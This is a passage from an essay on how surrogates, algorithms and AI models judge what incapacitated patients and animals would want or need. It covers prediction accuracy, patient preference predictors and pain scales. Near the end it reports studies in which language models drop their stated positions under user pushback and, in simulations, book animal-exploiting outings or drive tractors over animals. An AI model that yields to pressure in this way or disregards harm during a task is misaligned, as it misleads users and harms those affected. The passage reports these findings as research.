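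Most surrogates don't try to impose their own wishes. The older couples in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should follow their partner's wishes, but they couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some people don't try to put their own wishes aside. In *Factors underlying surrogate medical decision-making in middle eastern and east Asian women*, Middle Eastern women who took a surrogate's point of view gave what they would want for themselves as much weight as what the patient preferred.

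Projection can be a reasonable method because spouses often share a religion, a circle of friends and a memory of how somebody's father died, so one spouse's answer is some evidence of the other's. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, raise the possibility that surrogates' predictions rest more on this shared background than on knowledge of the patient. They asked 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, and parents and children to rank 47 statements about the end of life, and concluded that surrogates didn't predict the patients' rankings well enough. Projection fails when the patient differs from her family, which is when she most needs them to notice. It is also least useful for beings very unlike the surrogate, as when the British committee objected to fine wire for hens because it looked uncomfortable.

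Asking more relatives doesn't seem to make predictions much more accurate. In *Surrogate Decision Making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) tested 253 members of 64 families on 24 medical scenarios. Accuracy differed little between surrogates chosen by the patient, surrogates assigned by law and families deciding together. A vote cancels out mistakes only if people make different ones, and relatives may well make the same ones.

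### Patients who change their answers

Surrogates also have to predict preferences that can change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked patients about their preferences more than once. In ten of these, at least half of the patients changed their preferences. Temporary factors such as mood, current health and how well patients understood their prognosis influenced the changes.

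Some preferences are steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 33 of 54 answered consistently about whether living longer was important to them, while 54 of 63 answered consistently about whether being comfortable was. This is mildly encouraging for anyone representing a being that can't speak, because comfort is also the easier of the two to observe.

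When people answer inconsistently, nobody can predict their answers perfectly. Suppose a woman has a settled opinion on every yes-or-no question but gives the wrong answer one time in ten because she is tired or misreads the scenario. If you ask her everything twice, her answers will match on 82 percent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A husband who knew her settled opinions perfectly would match her answers only 90 percent of the time. So some of the 32 percent that surrogates get wrong is probably due to patients' inconsistency. If her opinion itself has changed, we have to decide whether the surrogate should have predicted the old one or the new one, much as Margo's doctors did.

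### What a constant guess would score

Whether 68 percent is a good score depends on the questions. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a national survey of 1,311 adults, 75 percent of whom wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A stranger who always predicted refusal would be right about 75 percent of them.

Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

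A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose 75 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment, and their surrogates predict refusal 75 times but have no idea which patients would refuse. By chance, they will agree on refusal 56.25 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75) and on acceptance 6.25 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25). That is 62.5 percent agreement, but a kappa of 0. Surrogates who gave their own answers would get the same result if three quarters of them would refuse too and their choices were unrelated to their patients' choices.

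Suppose the surrogates score 68 percent. Their kappa is (0.68 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.15, so they know a little about the patients as individuals. The person who always predicts refusal scores 75 percent but has a kappa of 0.

| Out of 100 patients, 75 of whom would refuse | Always predict refusal | Surrogates who score 68 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 75 | 68 |
| Patients who want the treatment but don't get it | 25 | 16 |
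| Patients who would refuse the treatment but get it | 0 | 16 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.15 |

The constant guess makes fewer mistakes, but it withholds treatment from all 25 patients who wanted it, compared with 16 under the surrogates. If the treatment would keep them alive, those patients die against their wishes. A hospital therefore can't choose between the methods on accuracy alone, because the better one depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly withholding the treatment is more than about 1.8 times as bad as wrongly giving it, the surrogates do less harm despite their lower accuracy.

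In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tried a rule only slightly more complicated than a constant guess. It predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. They applied it to the scenarios from earlier studies that gave enough information. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 percent. (Both beat 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.)

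People who had known the patient for years were therefore only as accurate as a rule based solely on the patient's medical prospects. But relatives and the rule may have been right about different patients. For example, a wife may know that her husband would want every possible treatment even if he were in a coma, and the rule doesn't use that information.

### Predicting from other people

A patient preference predictor is an algorithm that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed building one from a large survey. In their proposal, as described in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), a random sample of the public would say what they would want in various medical situations and give facts about themselves such as age, gender and insurance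 status. The algorithm would learn which facts go with which preferences. When a patient lost capacity, doctors could then see what similar people tend to want.

Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who catches pneumonia. They think that if 90 percent of well-educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, this would be strong evidence that he would too.

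Predicting a patient's choices from those of similar people may be accurate, but many people find it a troubling way to decide whether he gets antibiotics. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares it to sentencing a criminal partly on how often people of his race reoffend. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, he argues that a decision about one person should depend on what moves that person. The correlations may also reflect something other than what patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this partly to mistrust of medicine. An algorithm trained on those records could mistake a group's distrust of its doctors for a wish for more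 treatment.

People's opinion of predictors depends on what the predictors are used for. Frey and colleagues asked 668 people, some imagining themselves as patients and some as relatives, how they would want a decision made for a patient who could not make it. A statistical rule was among their least favourite options. But *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had been surrogates, and 21 of them supported using a predictor, as long as surrogates decided how to use it. The other five said they went by the patient's best interests, so they had no use for a prediction.

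### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor to address the objection about group statistics. Developers would take a large language model, an AI system trained on enormous amounts of text, and train it further on material by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records, and answers the patient gave to questions about treatment while competent. Another suggestion is a game-like app that makes people trade, for example, survival against side effects. If the patient left too little material, the developers could add relatives' answers about what the patient would want. Doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" which treatment the patient would choose, how sure the patient would be, and how much say the family should have.

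Researchers have tested parts of this idea, but not yet a full system. The largest test by far, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model had only demographic facts, another had the kind of data found in health records, and the third had more about the person's own preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, with accuracy as high as 70.6 percent.

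Like the surrogates' 68 percent, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many participants wanted resuscitation. The models had learned a good deal if 55 percent did, but almost nothing if 70 percent did, because always guessing that a participant wanted it would then be about as accurate. Being more accurate than the participants' partners doesn't show that the models learned much, because partners can do worse than a constant guess too.

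In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients they generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost. Given 28 of the choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers picked the 28 at random, its accuracy was 69.9 percent. With only five examples, it was 53 percent, barely better than chance.

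GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might well score higher. But the test can't show that a model can distinguish one patient's preferences from another's. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same team, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, explains that the 70 percent came from data in which patients' preferences were much alike, and that it remained unclear whether language models could predict choices where people differ. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that giving a language model a richer description of a person does not make it represent that person faithfully.

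In a small study, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train an AI to speak for them about future care, and reported 86.7 percent agreement with it. This is an encouraging sign that people would accept such a proxy. But agreement from people who have just trained the proxy in a workshop is an easier test to pass than predicting answers they had recorded beforehand and hidden from it.

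No hospital was using patient preference predictors as of late 2025, 18 years after they were first proposed. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, blame the design more than ethical concerns. Developers had imagined predictors as a sort of automated advance directive, giving a few general preferences for every situation. Such preferences are little use to an intensive care team that has to decide quickly about a particular brain injury.

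### Unnecessary or unhelpful

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Beatrice Marchegiani argues that the personalised predictor can't do what it is meant to do. She reasons that if the patient's emails, messages and records contain evidence of what she would want, the family and doctors would do better to read that evidence themselves. Without such evidence, the model will still produce an answer, drawn from patterns in other people's writing. It is then doing the same thing as the population-based predictor, although its answer appears to reflect the patient's own wishes.

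Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed for life if she survived. Perhaps she told a close friend a month ago that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A predictor trained on her messages might correctly report that she would refuse life support, but its report would leave out that she had recently and seriously told someone she trusted how she felt.

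Or suppose that Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that condemns withdrawing life support, and her messages often repeat its teaching. Lately she has told a friend that she has doubts, while telling her family what they want to hear. A model that learns from frequency will probably repeat the church's view, because she expressed it far more often than her doubts.

Marchegiani would use AI as a search engine instead. A "patient preference retriever" would search everything Alice wrote and quote her relevant statements, both for and against, with the date, the recipient and a link to the original. Her family and doctors would then weigh them. Marchegiani acknowledges that the search might miss something, leave the family as undecided as before, or expose an affair or a friend's secrets to the people Alice was hiding them from. An independent person bound by confidentiality could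 check the results before the family sees them.

The retriever works better than the predictor when there is something to quote. But the dilemma leaves out a common kind of evidence, made up of many items that reveal little individually but a lot together. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study from outside end-of-life care, fitted a small neural network to 20 of each person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. The network predicted the person's other choices with 82 percent accuracy when people had to pick someone. None of the 20 choices stated the answer to a new one, and a relative who read them all might not have seen the pattern.

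However, this result doesn't support the design that Earp and colleagues favour, because large language models' predictions hardly improved when the researchers showed them the same examples. That fits Sharadin's technical objection that there is no reason to expect a system trained to predict the next piece of text to predict medical preferences. Climate models also make predictions, but not about whether a patient would want dialysis. Politeness or punctuation can also change a language model's answers, so doctors might get a different prediction about the same patient by phrasing the question differently.

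In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept that prompt wording is a problem. They suggest testing prompts systematically, combining the answers to several of them, and letting doctors use only prompts that have passed testing. They add that human surrogates are also swayed by how a question is framed. Some critics had also warned that a personalised model might fall back on majority opinion, a worry close to Marchegiani's. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on how developers train the model, and that only experiments can settle it. Two of those critics, Starke and Jox, have since helped to build the Swiss predictor.

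Comparing methods by experiment is a sensible way to answer a technical objection, but it is less persuasive when the evidence looks stronger than it is. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and values with about 85 percent accuracy. Gilbert + Tobin's *Just how human is AI becoming* reports that the model matched 68.8 percent of people's answers to a social survey. Two weeks later, the same people repeated their own answers only 81 percent of the time, and dividing 68.8 by 81 gives 85 percent. The adjustment is reasonable, but the adjusted figure is not directly comparable with the unadjusted 68 percent for human surrogates.

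Earp and colleagues also imagine the predictor explaining its predictions. Its explanation might cite an email John once wrote about a friend's father who couldn't communicate after a stroke, in which John said he would never want to be kept alive like that. This would be useful to the family, but Marchegiani's retriever would find essentially the same thing.

Sharadin's moral objection is that a system rewarded for accurate predictions can also succeed by making people easier to predict, as a video site might by nudging viewers towards predictable tastes. A man in a coma can no longer be influenced this way, but he could have been earlier, for instance if a predictor drafted his advance directive and he signed it because it sounded about right. The danger is greater still for someone like the woman with the bad hip, whose carers control nearly everything she can choose. If an AI predicted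 she would take orange juice, and so had the staff offer her nothing else, it would soon score highly for accuracy.

### Patients who could never have answered

Every accuracy figure in this research comes from people who could say what they would choose. Earp and colleagues explain why nobody can check a prediction about a patient who has lost capacity. There may be no record of the patient's opinion, and the patient can't confirm it now. The patient may die without ever confirming it, or may recover and give a different answer than they would have before the illness, which may have changed them. Earp and colleagues conclude that we should use the best approximations we have and compare them with one another.

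Researchers can't test these methods even indirectly for the woman with the bad hip. They can test a method on people who have capacity and assume that it works for similar people who later lose it. But she never had the kind of opinion that these methods predict, and there may be no choice of hers to get right. We therefore don't know how accurate a method that scores 80 percent on retired Swiss couples would be for her.

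Using one of these predictors on her could be dangerous. The rule that tied with surrogates predicts that patients will refuse life-saving treatment unless they have some chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. She will never reason about her future or communicate in words, so the rule, applied strictly, would predict that she'd refuse antibiotics for pneumonia and every other life-saving treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues based the rule on surveys of adults who dread losing abilities they have, but she never had those abilities, and she likes her music.

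A predictor with better demographic data would have the same fault, because the women of forty in its data, unlike her, could all answer a survey. For the same reason, the Massachusetts judges refused to infer Saikewicz's choice from the choices of patients who understood what chemotherapy was for. A personalised predictor would have no emails of hers to learn from, only other people's notes about her, so it would predict what her carers think. She is always on the unhelpful side of Marchegiani's dilemma. A retriever might still help if it searched those notes for dated observations, such as how she behaved after her last dental treatment, and showed who made them.

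The simplest partial check is to predict choices that a being is about to make. Researchers could show a program how hard a mink pushes to reach six of the seven compartments in the fur-farm experiment, then have it predict how hard the mink will push to reach the seventh. The woman's sister, her carers and an AI could each write down which of two drinks or songs she will choose before anyone offers them. Their predictions would count only if they were more accurate than always guessing her usual favourite. A good score would show that somebody can read her everyday tastes, which is worth knowing before they interpret anything harder.

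A more demanding test would use choices that change with experience. Dawkins's caged hens tended to prefer the cage at first and the run later. If a program could predict a hen's later choice from her behaviour before she got used to the run, it would have correctly inferred what she would want if she knew more. This is a small part of what extrapolation is meant to do, and the hen's later choice would show whether the prediction was right. The method can't go much further, because experience can't give a hen an opinion about a choice she can't understand.

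Patients who regain speech offer another way to check predictions. Earp and colleagues suggest asking people who are about to lose capacity for their preferences, then asking again if they recover. Researchers could also record what relatives or an AI thought a patient wanted while she couldn't speak, and ask her afterwards whether they were right. The sample would be biased because it would leave out everyone who died. A patient who is glad to be alive may also approve of treatment she would have refused at the time, and she may remember the weeks when she couldn't speak poorly. She also had opinions before she fell ill, so her answers can't show how accurate predictions are for someone who never formed any.

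Researchers could also run the standard test with most of the evidence hidden. They would recruit people who can answer questions about treatment, but give the AI only what it would have for the woman with the hip: video of their behaviour, medical measurements and a carer's notes, with everything they said or wrote removed. If the AI couldn't beat a constant guess for these people, nobody should trust it to predict what she would choose. Beating that guess would show that behaviour can reveal people's opinions about treatment when they have them.

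## Can welfare be judged from outside without the judge's own values?

The woman with the bad hip has no opinion about surgery for an AI to get right or wrong, but there is a fact about whether her hip hurts. This seems to favor the third view, which asks how her life is going and what would improve it. However, she can't tell anyone whether they have answered correctly, and the evidence from people who can isn't encouraging.

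### Lives that look worse from outside

*Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues, 1994) asked 233 emergency doctors, nurses and technicians to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 percent thought they would be glad to be alive, but 92 percent of people who had such injuries were glad to be alive. *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care* (Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 714 American doctors, and 82 percent said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people.

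Researchers call this mismatch the disability paradox, after a 1999 paper by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, who interviewed 153 disabled people. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. (Nearly half didn't, which is easy to forget when people cite the paradox.)

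Parents know their children far better than doctors do, but they also misjudge how good a child's life is. Saroj Saigal and colleagues (1999), in *Differences in Preferences for Neonatal Outcomes*, described several imaginary children with different disabilities to 742 people. At least one of these lives was rated as worse than death by 64 percent of the doctors and nurses who worked with newborns and by 45 percent of the parents. Melanie White-Koning and colleagues (2007), in *Determinants of Child-Parent Agreement in Quality-of-Life Reports*, compared the answers of 500 European children with cerebral palsy with those of their parents. On average, the parents gave lower scores than the children in eight of ten areas of life, and parents under stress tended to give lower scores. But where parents rated a child's life higher than the child did, the main explanation was that the child reported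 severe pain.

For another 318 children in the same project, the researchers had only the parents' scores because the children, like the woman with the hip, couldn't answer for themselves.

One explanation for the gap is that disabled people use the scale differently, just as an eighty-year-old may call her health good when she means good for her age. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* grants that this happens but argues it can't be the main cause. Healthy people who imagine a disability focus on what it would change, forget the rest of life, and underestimate how far they would adapt. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. For a week, 49 kidney patients and 49 healthy people carried devices that prompted them at random moments to report how they felt. The two groups' moods were much the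 same, although healthy people expected life on dialysis to feel far worse.

However, outsiders are partly right, because a person who becomes disabled can be worse off than before and still much better off than a doctor would guess. Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, used German and British surveys that had begun before people became disabled, and found that their satisfaction with life fell substantially and recovered little. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* also cites studies that found a long-term decline.

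Somebody disabled from birth cannot compare their life with a time before the disability. *A Matter of Taste?*, which draws on research with people who have a fatal nerve disease and a feeding tube, rejects the idea that people judge how good their lives are by adding up good and bad things. They treat the disability as a fact of life and report the good things they still have. Constant pain and exhaustion are different because they prevent people from having any good experiences.

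The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that we can dismiss disabled people's contentment as adaptation to low expectations only if we have already decided that disability is bad for them. More surveys won't settle whether contentment that comes from adapting should count, because a hedonist can accept happiness however it came about, while an objective-list theorist may still count being unable to walk as a loss.

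An AI that learned to rate lives from doctors' ratings would learn their pessimism too. If it made the same mistakes as the parents, it might give too much weight to walking and too little to pain when considering the woman's hip. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* warns that bias enters when someone else judges a patient's life without considering what gave the patient pleasure or purpose. To avoid that bias, the AI would start with what music and her sister bring to the woman's life.

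### Operating on babies

Outsiders can also underestimate suffering. In 1985 surgeons in Washington operated on the heart of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby, after giving him a drug that paralysed him but did not relieve pain. He died some weeks later. When his mother, Jill Lawson, found out, the anaesthetist told her nobody had shown that premature babies feel pain.

Many doctors thought that newborns' nerves were too immature for them to feel pain and that their cries and struggles were reflexes. They also feared, with some reason, that anaesthetics could kill a fragile baby. So surgeons often operated with a paralysing drug and little else. The drug stopped babies from crying or struggling, which hid evidence that they felt pain.

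K. J. S. Anand and colleagues tested the practice in *Randomised Trial of Fentanyl Anaesthesia in Preterm Babies Undergoing Surgery* (1987). Sixteen premature babies needed the same heart operation. All received a paralysing drug and nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and eight chosen at random also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The eight without fentanyl had much larger rises in stress hormones, blood sugar and lactate. They broke down more muscle protein over the following days and had more trouble with circulation and metabolism.

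Anand and Paul Hickey followed this with *Halothane-Morphine Compared with High-Dose Sufentanil* (1992), a trial of 45 newborns having heart surgery. Four of the 15 babies given the lighter anaesthetic died, but none of the 30 given deep anaesthesia with an opioid did.

Neither trial proved that the babies had felt pain, since stress hormones can rise in an unconscious patient. But the babies did better with stronger drugs, which undermined the medical case for withholding them. By the end of 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics had said that a baby's age alone didn't justify withholding anaesthesia.

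The trials corrected a mistake of fact, but the doctors had also made a choice about the burden of proof. They had required proof that babies feel pain before treating them for it, when they could have treated them until someone proved that they don't. That choice depended on how bad the doctors thought it would be to treat babies who felt no pain, compared with leaving real pain untreated.

### Scoring pain by watching

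Nurses now often use a checklist for patients who can't describe their pain. FLACC, which Sandra Merkel and colleagues published in 1997, stands for the five things a nurse watches:

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Relaxed or smiling | Sometimes grimaces | Often frowns, jaw clenched |
| Legs | Relaxed | Restless or tense | Kicking or drawn up |
| Activity | Lies quietly | Squirms | Arched, rigid or jerking |
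| Cry | None | Moans or whimpers | Cries steadily or screams |
| Consolability | Content | Calms when touched or spoken to | Hard to comfort |

Merkel and colleagues tested the scale on 89 children aged two months to seven years who had just had surgery. They checked whether two observers gave similar scores, whether the scores matched another scale and the nurses' impressions, and whether the scores fell after the children were given painkillers.

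Agreement between observers shows that they see the same behaviour, but they could all misread it. The painkiller test is better because it doesn't depend only on opinion. But opioids also make children sleepy, so a child may stop squirming while still in pain.

This scale might fail for the woman with the hip. Suppose she always lies with her legs drawn up, and moans when she is enjoying her music. On a good day she scores 3. If severe pain makes her go silent and still, her score falls to 2. In *The Revised FLACC Observational Pain Tool*, Shobha Malviya and colleagues (2006) addressed this problem by letting parents add their own child's signs of pain, and tested the new version on 52 children with cognitive impairments. This improves the scale but brings back the parents' judgment, which the scale was meant to constrain.

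Lynn Breau and colleagues (2002) tested a longer checklist in *Psychometric Properties of the Non-communicating Children's Pain Checklist-Revised*. Carers of 71 children with severe intellectual disabilities filled it in once when they thought the child was in pain and once when they didn't. A cut-off of 7 points caught 84 percent of the painful occasions. A lower cut-off would catch more but also cause more false alarms and unnecessary medication, so whoever sets it has to decide how much worse untreated pain is than an unneeded drug. The 84 percent also measures agreement with carers, so pain the carers never noticed isn't counted as missed.

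Fear and loneliness can look like pain too. Claud Regnard and colleagues (2007) argue in *Understanding Distress in People with Severe Communication Difficulties* that no behaviour is specific to pain, and that carers should learn how each person shows distress before working out the cause. The woman on the ward might score high because her hip hurts or because her sister has gone home.

Measuring the body directly doesn't always help in judging welfare. Hospitals give babies sugar solution before a heel prick because it lowers their pain scores. In *Oral Sucrose as an Analgesic Drug for Procedural Pain in Newborn Infants* (2010), Rebeccah Slater and colleagues randomly gave 59 newborns sugar solution or plain water. The sugar group averaged 5.8 on a pain scale and the water group 8.5, but scalp electrodes recorded about the same pain-related brain activity in both. Either the sugar reduced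 the pain in some way the electrodes couldn't detect, or it only stopped the babies from showing the pain.

### Comparing a hen with an octopus

Judging animal welfare often requires comparing pain across species as well as detecting it. *Welfare Range Estimates*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates welfare ranges for eleven farmed species. A welfare range is the gap between the best and worst states an animal can experience, as a fraction of the human gap. If the range for chickens is 0.1, a hen's best and worst experiences are a tenth as intense as a person's, assuming the good and bad halves of the range are equal.

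The researchers began with theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or choose. They listed over 90 traits that, on those theories, might go with more intense feelings, and searched the scientific literature for evidence that each species had them. They then combined the results in several models, adjusted for how fast each species might experience time, and multiplied by the probability that it is sentient.

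Suppose that moving a hen out of a cage improves her life by a quarter of the bad half of her welfare range. If that range is 0.1, a year out of the cage is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 years of healthy human life. With Rethink Priorities' middle estimate for chickens, 0.332, it is worth 0.083 years. But the estimates run from 0.002 at the 5th percentile to 0.869 at the 95th, so the benefit could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.217 years, a more than 400-fold difference.

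The order of the species can also change without any new evidence about the animals. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives a slightly different set of figures, which include a model based on neuron counts:

| | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.327 | 0.326 | 0.856 |
| Octopuses | 0.238 | 0.349 | 1.527 |

Chickens rank above octopuses by the median but below them by the mean, because the mean gives weight to the small chance that octopuses' experiences are more intense than ours. Somebody who thinks, as Moret does, that a modest chance of terrible suffering should weigh heavily has a reason to use the mean, while somebody who is wary of relying on unlikely possibilities will prefer the median. These two people could protect different animals even if they agreed on every fact about octopuses.

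Missing evidence causes a similar problem. Bees score 0.071 and salmon 0.056, a result that Rethink Priorities itself finds implausible. It treats a trait that nobody has studied as evidence against the animal, and suspects that fish score low largely because of a lack of research. In an invented example with ten traits, researchers have found five in bees, ruled out four and never looked for one. In salmon, they have found four, ruled out one and never looked for five. If unstudied traits count as absent, bees score five out of ten and salmon four. If only studied traits count, salmon score four out of five, or 80 percent, and bees score five out of nine, or 56 percent.

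Neuron counts would also put salmon ahead, since a bee has only about a million neurons. Rethink Priorities argues that neuron counts shouldn't be the only measure but can't be dismissed either. It left bees ranked above salmon because it knew of no non-arbitrary way to adjust the scores. That is more honest than changing the numbers until they look right. Rethink Priorities also says it has no independent way to check the estimates, and calls them placeholders.

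The estimates concern typical members of a species, and it would be a mistake to apply the method to individual people. Several of the traits indicate complex thought or decision-making, and the woman with the hip would score low on those. An AI that reasoned from her score could conclude that her pain is less intense than her surgeon's, although nothing about her groans supports that conclusion.

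### AI models' judgments about animals

Some evidence suggests that AI models would lean that way. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models dilemmas in which there was medicine for only one of two dying individuals. The descriptions varied the individuals' mental abilities but kept their capacity to suffer the same. The models had no preference between a human and an equally able chimpanzee, while people in an earlier study chose the human. Five of the seven models preferred a more able chimpanzee to a less able human. Nearly all the models strongly favoured the more able of two humans, whereas people did so only weakly. The researchers acknowledge that mentioning ability may have prompted the models to use it, but a hospital's notes on the woman would include it too.

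Jotautaitė and colleagues also built SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 remarks such as a user's praise for new buffalo-hide boots. On average, models classified 86 percent of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating by species), so they had clearly learned the concept, but they classified only 34 percent as morally wrong. Whether 34 percent is too low depends on whether acts such as buying leather boots are wrong, but a model gets full marks only if it condemns every remark.

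AnimalHarmBench had the same difficulty. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with AI and animals, explains that the benchmark's first version marked models down for helping with illegal animal rescues but treated legal factory farming as neutral. A model could therefore score well by deferring to the law. The second version, since renamed ANIMA, has 26 questions and scores the reasoning on up to 13 criteria. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), another AI model marks each answer pass or fail on every criterion that applies, and the final score is the average.

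In one question, a model must choose whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar. One model chose the boar because farmers can breed more pigs, and it failed the criterion on prejudice. A reader objected that someone could disagree with this answer without finding it prejudiced. The designers replied that the model hadn't based its choice on the animals' ability to suffer. Their reply is consistent, but it assumes that the ability to suffer should decide the choice, and a conservationist would disagree.

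A model's answers about animals may also differ from what it does when a user wants something else. Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, ran about 1,088 conversations with each of seven models. After the model stated its position on an animal's welfare, a simulated user pushed back three times, for example by pointing out that better standards would raise prices. Claude Opus 4.7's defense of the animal weakened noticeably between the first push and the last in 29 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-5.5 and 59 percent for Mistral Small. The models defended pets most firmly, then wild animals, farmed animals and invertebrates.

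It isn't always a failure when the model concedes something to a user, since a user who doubts that oysters feel pain has a point. Three human experts scored a sample of the conversations for how well the model held its position. They barely agreed with one another, and the AI judge gave higher scores than they did. The ranking of the models may be informative, but the scores depend a lot on who does the scoring.

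Other tests measure actions. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for enthusiastic tourists who never mentioned animals. Picking at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 percent of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7 percent of the time and the worst 19 percent. The researchers made the harmful outing the closest match to each request, so a low score may reflect obedience as much as indifference. When they told the models that they worked for a company that cared about people, animals and places, scores rose by 17 to 77 points.

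The results also varied oddly between outings. The models avoided the harmful option 83 percent of the time when it was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but 1 percent of the time when it was a marine park in Orlando. They tended to do better on activities whose public coverage focuses on animal welfare. They may have learned which practices people complain about rather than what a captive dolphin's life is like.

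*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would use fuel to spare animals while driving simulated tractors to harvest corn. When an animal stood in the way, a model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually took two units of fuel from a supply with plenty to spare. With an instruction to act morally, the models ran over between 0.4 and 98.8 percent of the animals they met. Without it, each of the six reasoning models compared ran over at least 84 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig was a living creature when given the instruction, but called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" when the instruction was absent.

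No real pig died, and some models noted that they were playing a game. But the concern weakened easily even when the researchers had asked for it. Adding four points about how to drive raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3 to 18 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4 to 39 percent.

Training can weaken concern too. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a small model already trained on documents about compassion for animals and trained it further on examples of helpful answers. Its ANIMA score on English questions fell from 60.2 to 35.7 percent. Training on computer code instead left the score at 65.2 percent, not significantly different from the starting score.

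The Anima International team also found that models differ most after a user objects. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Still, if a hospital manager wanted the cheaper care plan, the woman with the hip would be in a similar position to the animals, because she isn't giving the AI its instructions.

### What can be checked

People who favour best interests can accept all this and reply that substituted judgment depends at least as much on the judge's values. Whoever builds a reasoning version of the old dog has to decide how patient to make him. Surrogates, too, often predict that the person they represent would want what they would want themselves. Claims about welfare can at least be tested against evidence that nobody chose, such as a hormone level or a limp.

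The woman's carers could test whether her hip hurts by writing down how they expect painkillers to change her behaviour if it does, then giving her a proper course for two weeks. If she sleeps better, groans less while dressing and walks to the window more often, they have good evidence that the hip was hurting her. A colleague who doesn't know when the drugs started could score videos of her. The carers don't need a theory of well-being to do this, but no similar trial could show what she would think of surgery if she understood it.

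A defender of substituted judgment could answer that some small extrapolations can also be tested, such as the prediction that Dawkins's hens would come to prefer the run, and that nobody disputes the part of welfare that can be checked. All four views favour relieving her pain. People disagree about whether weeks of severe pain are worth years of comfort, which no blood test can measure. The sugar trial shows that even the physical evidence can conflict, so somebody has to decide which sign to believe.

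That is a fair limit on the reply, but the best-interests standard still has an important advantage, because mistakes about plain facts can do enormous harm. The surgeons who operated on paralysed babies thought the babies felt no pain, not that their pain was unimportant. A trial with sixteen babies helped to change the surgeons' minds.

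## Combining the standards and checking whoever applies them

A trial of painkillers might show whether the woman's hip hurts, but her sister and the hospital would still need a standard for deciding about the operation. Legislators and judges usually rank the standards, and a surrogate moves to the next one when she can't apply the one before it.

### The usual order

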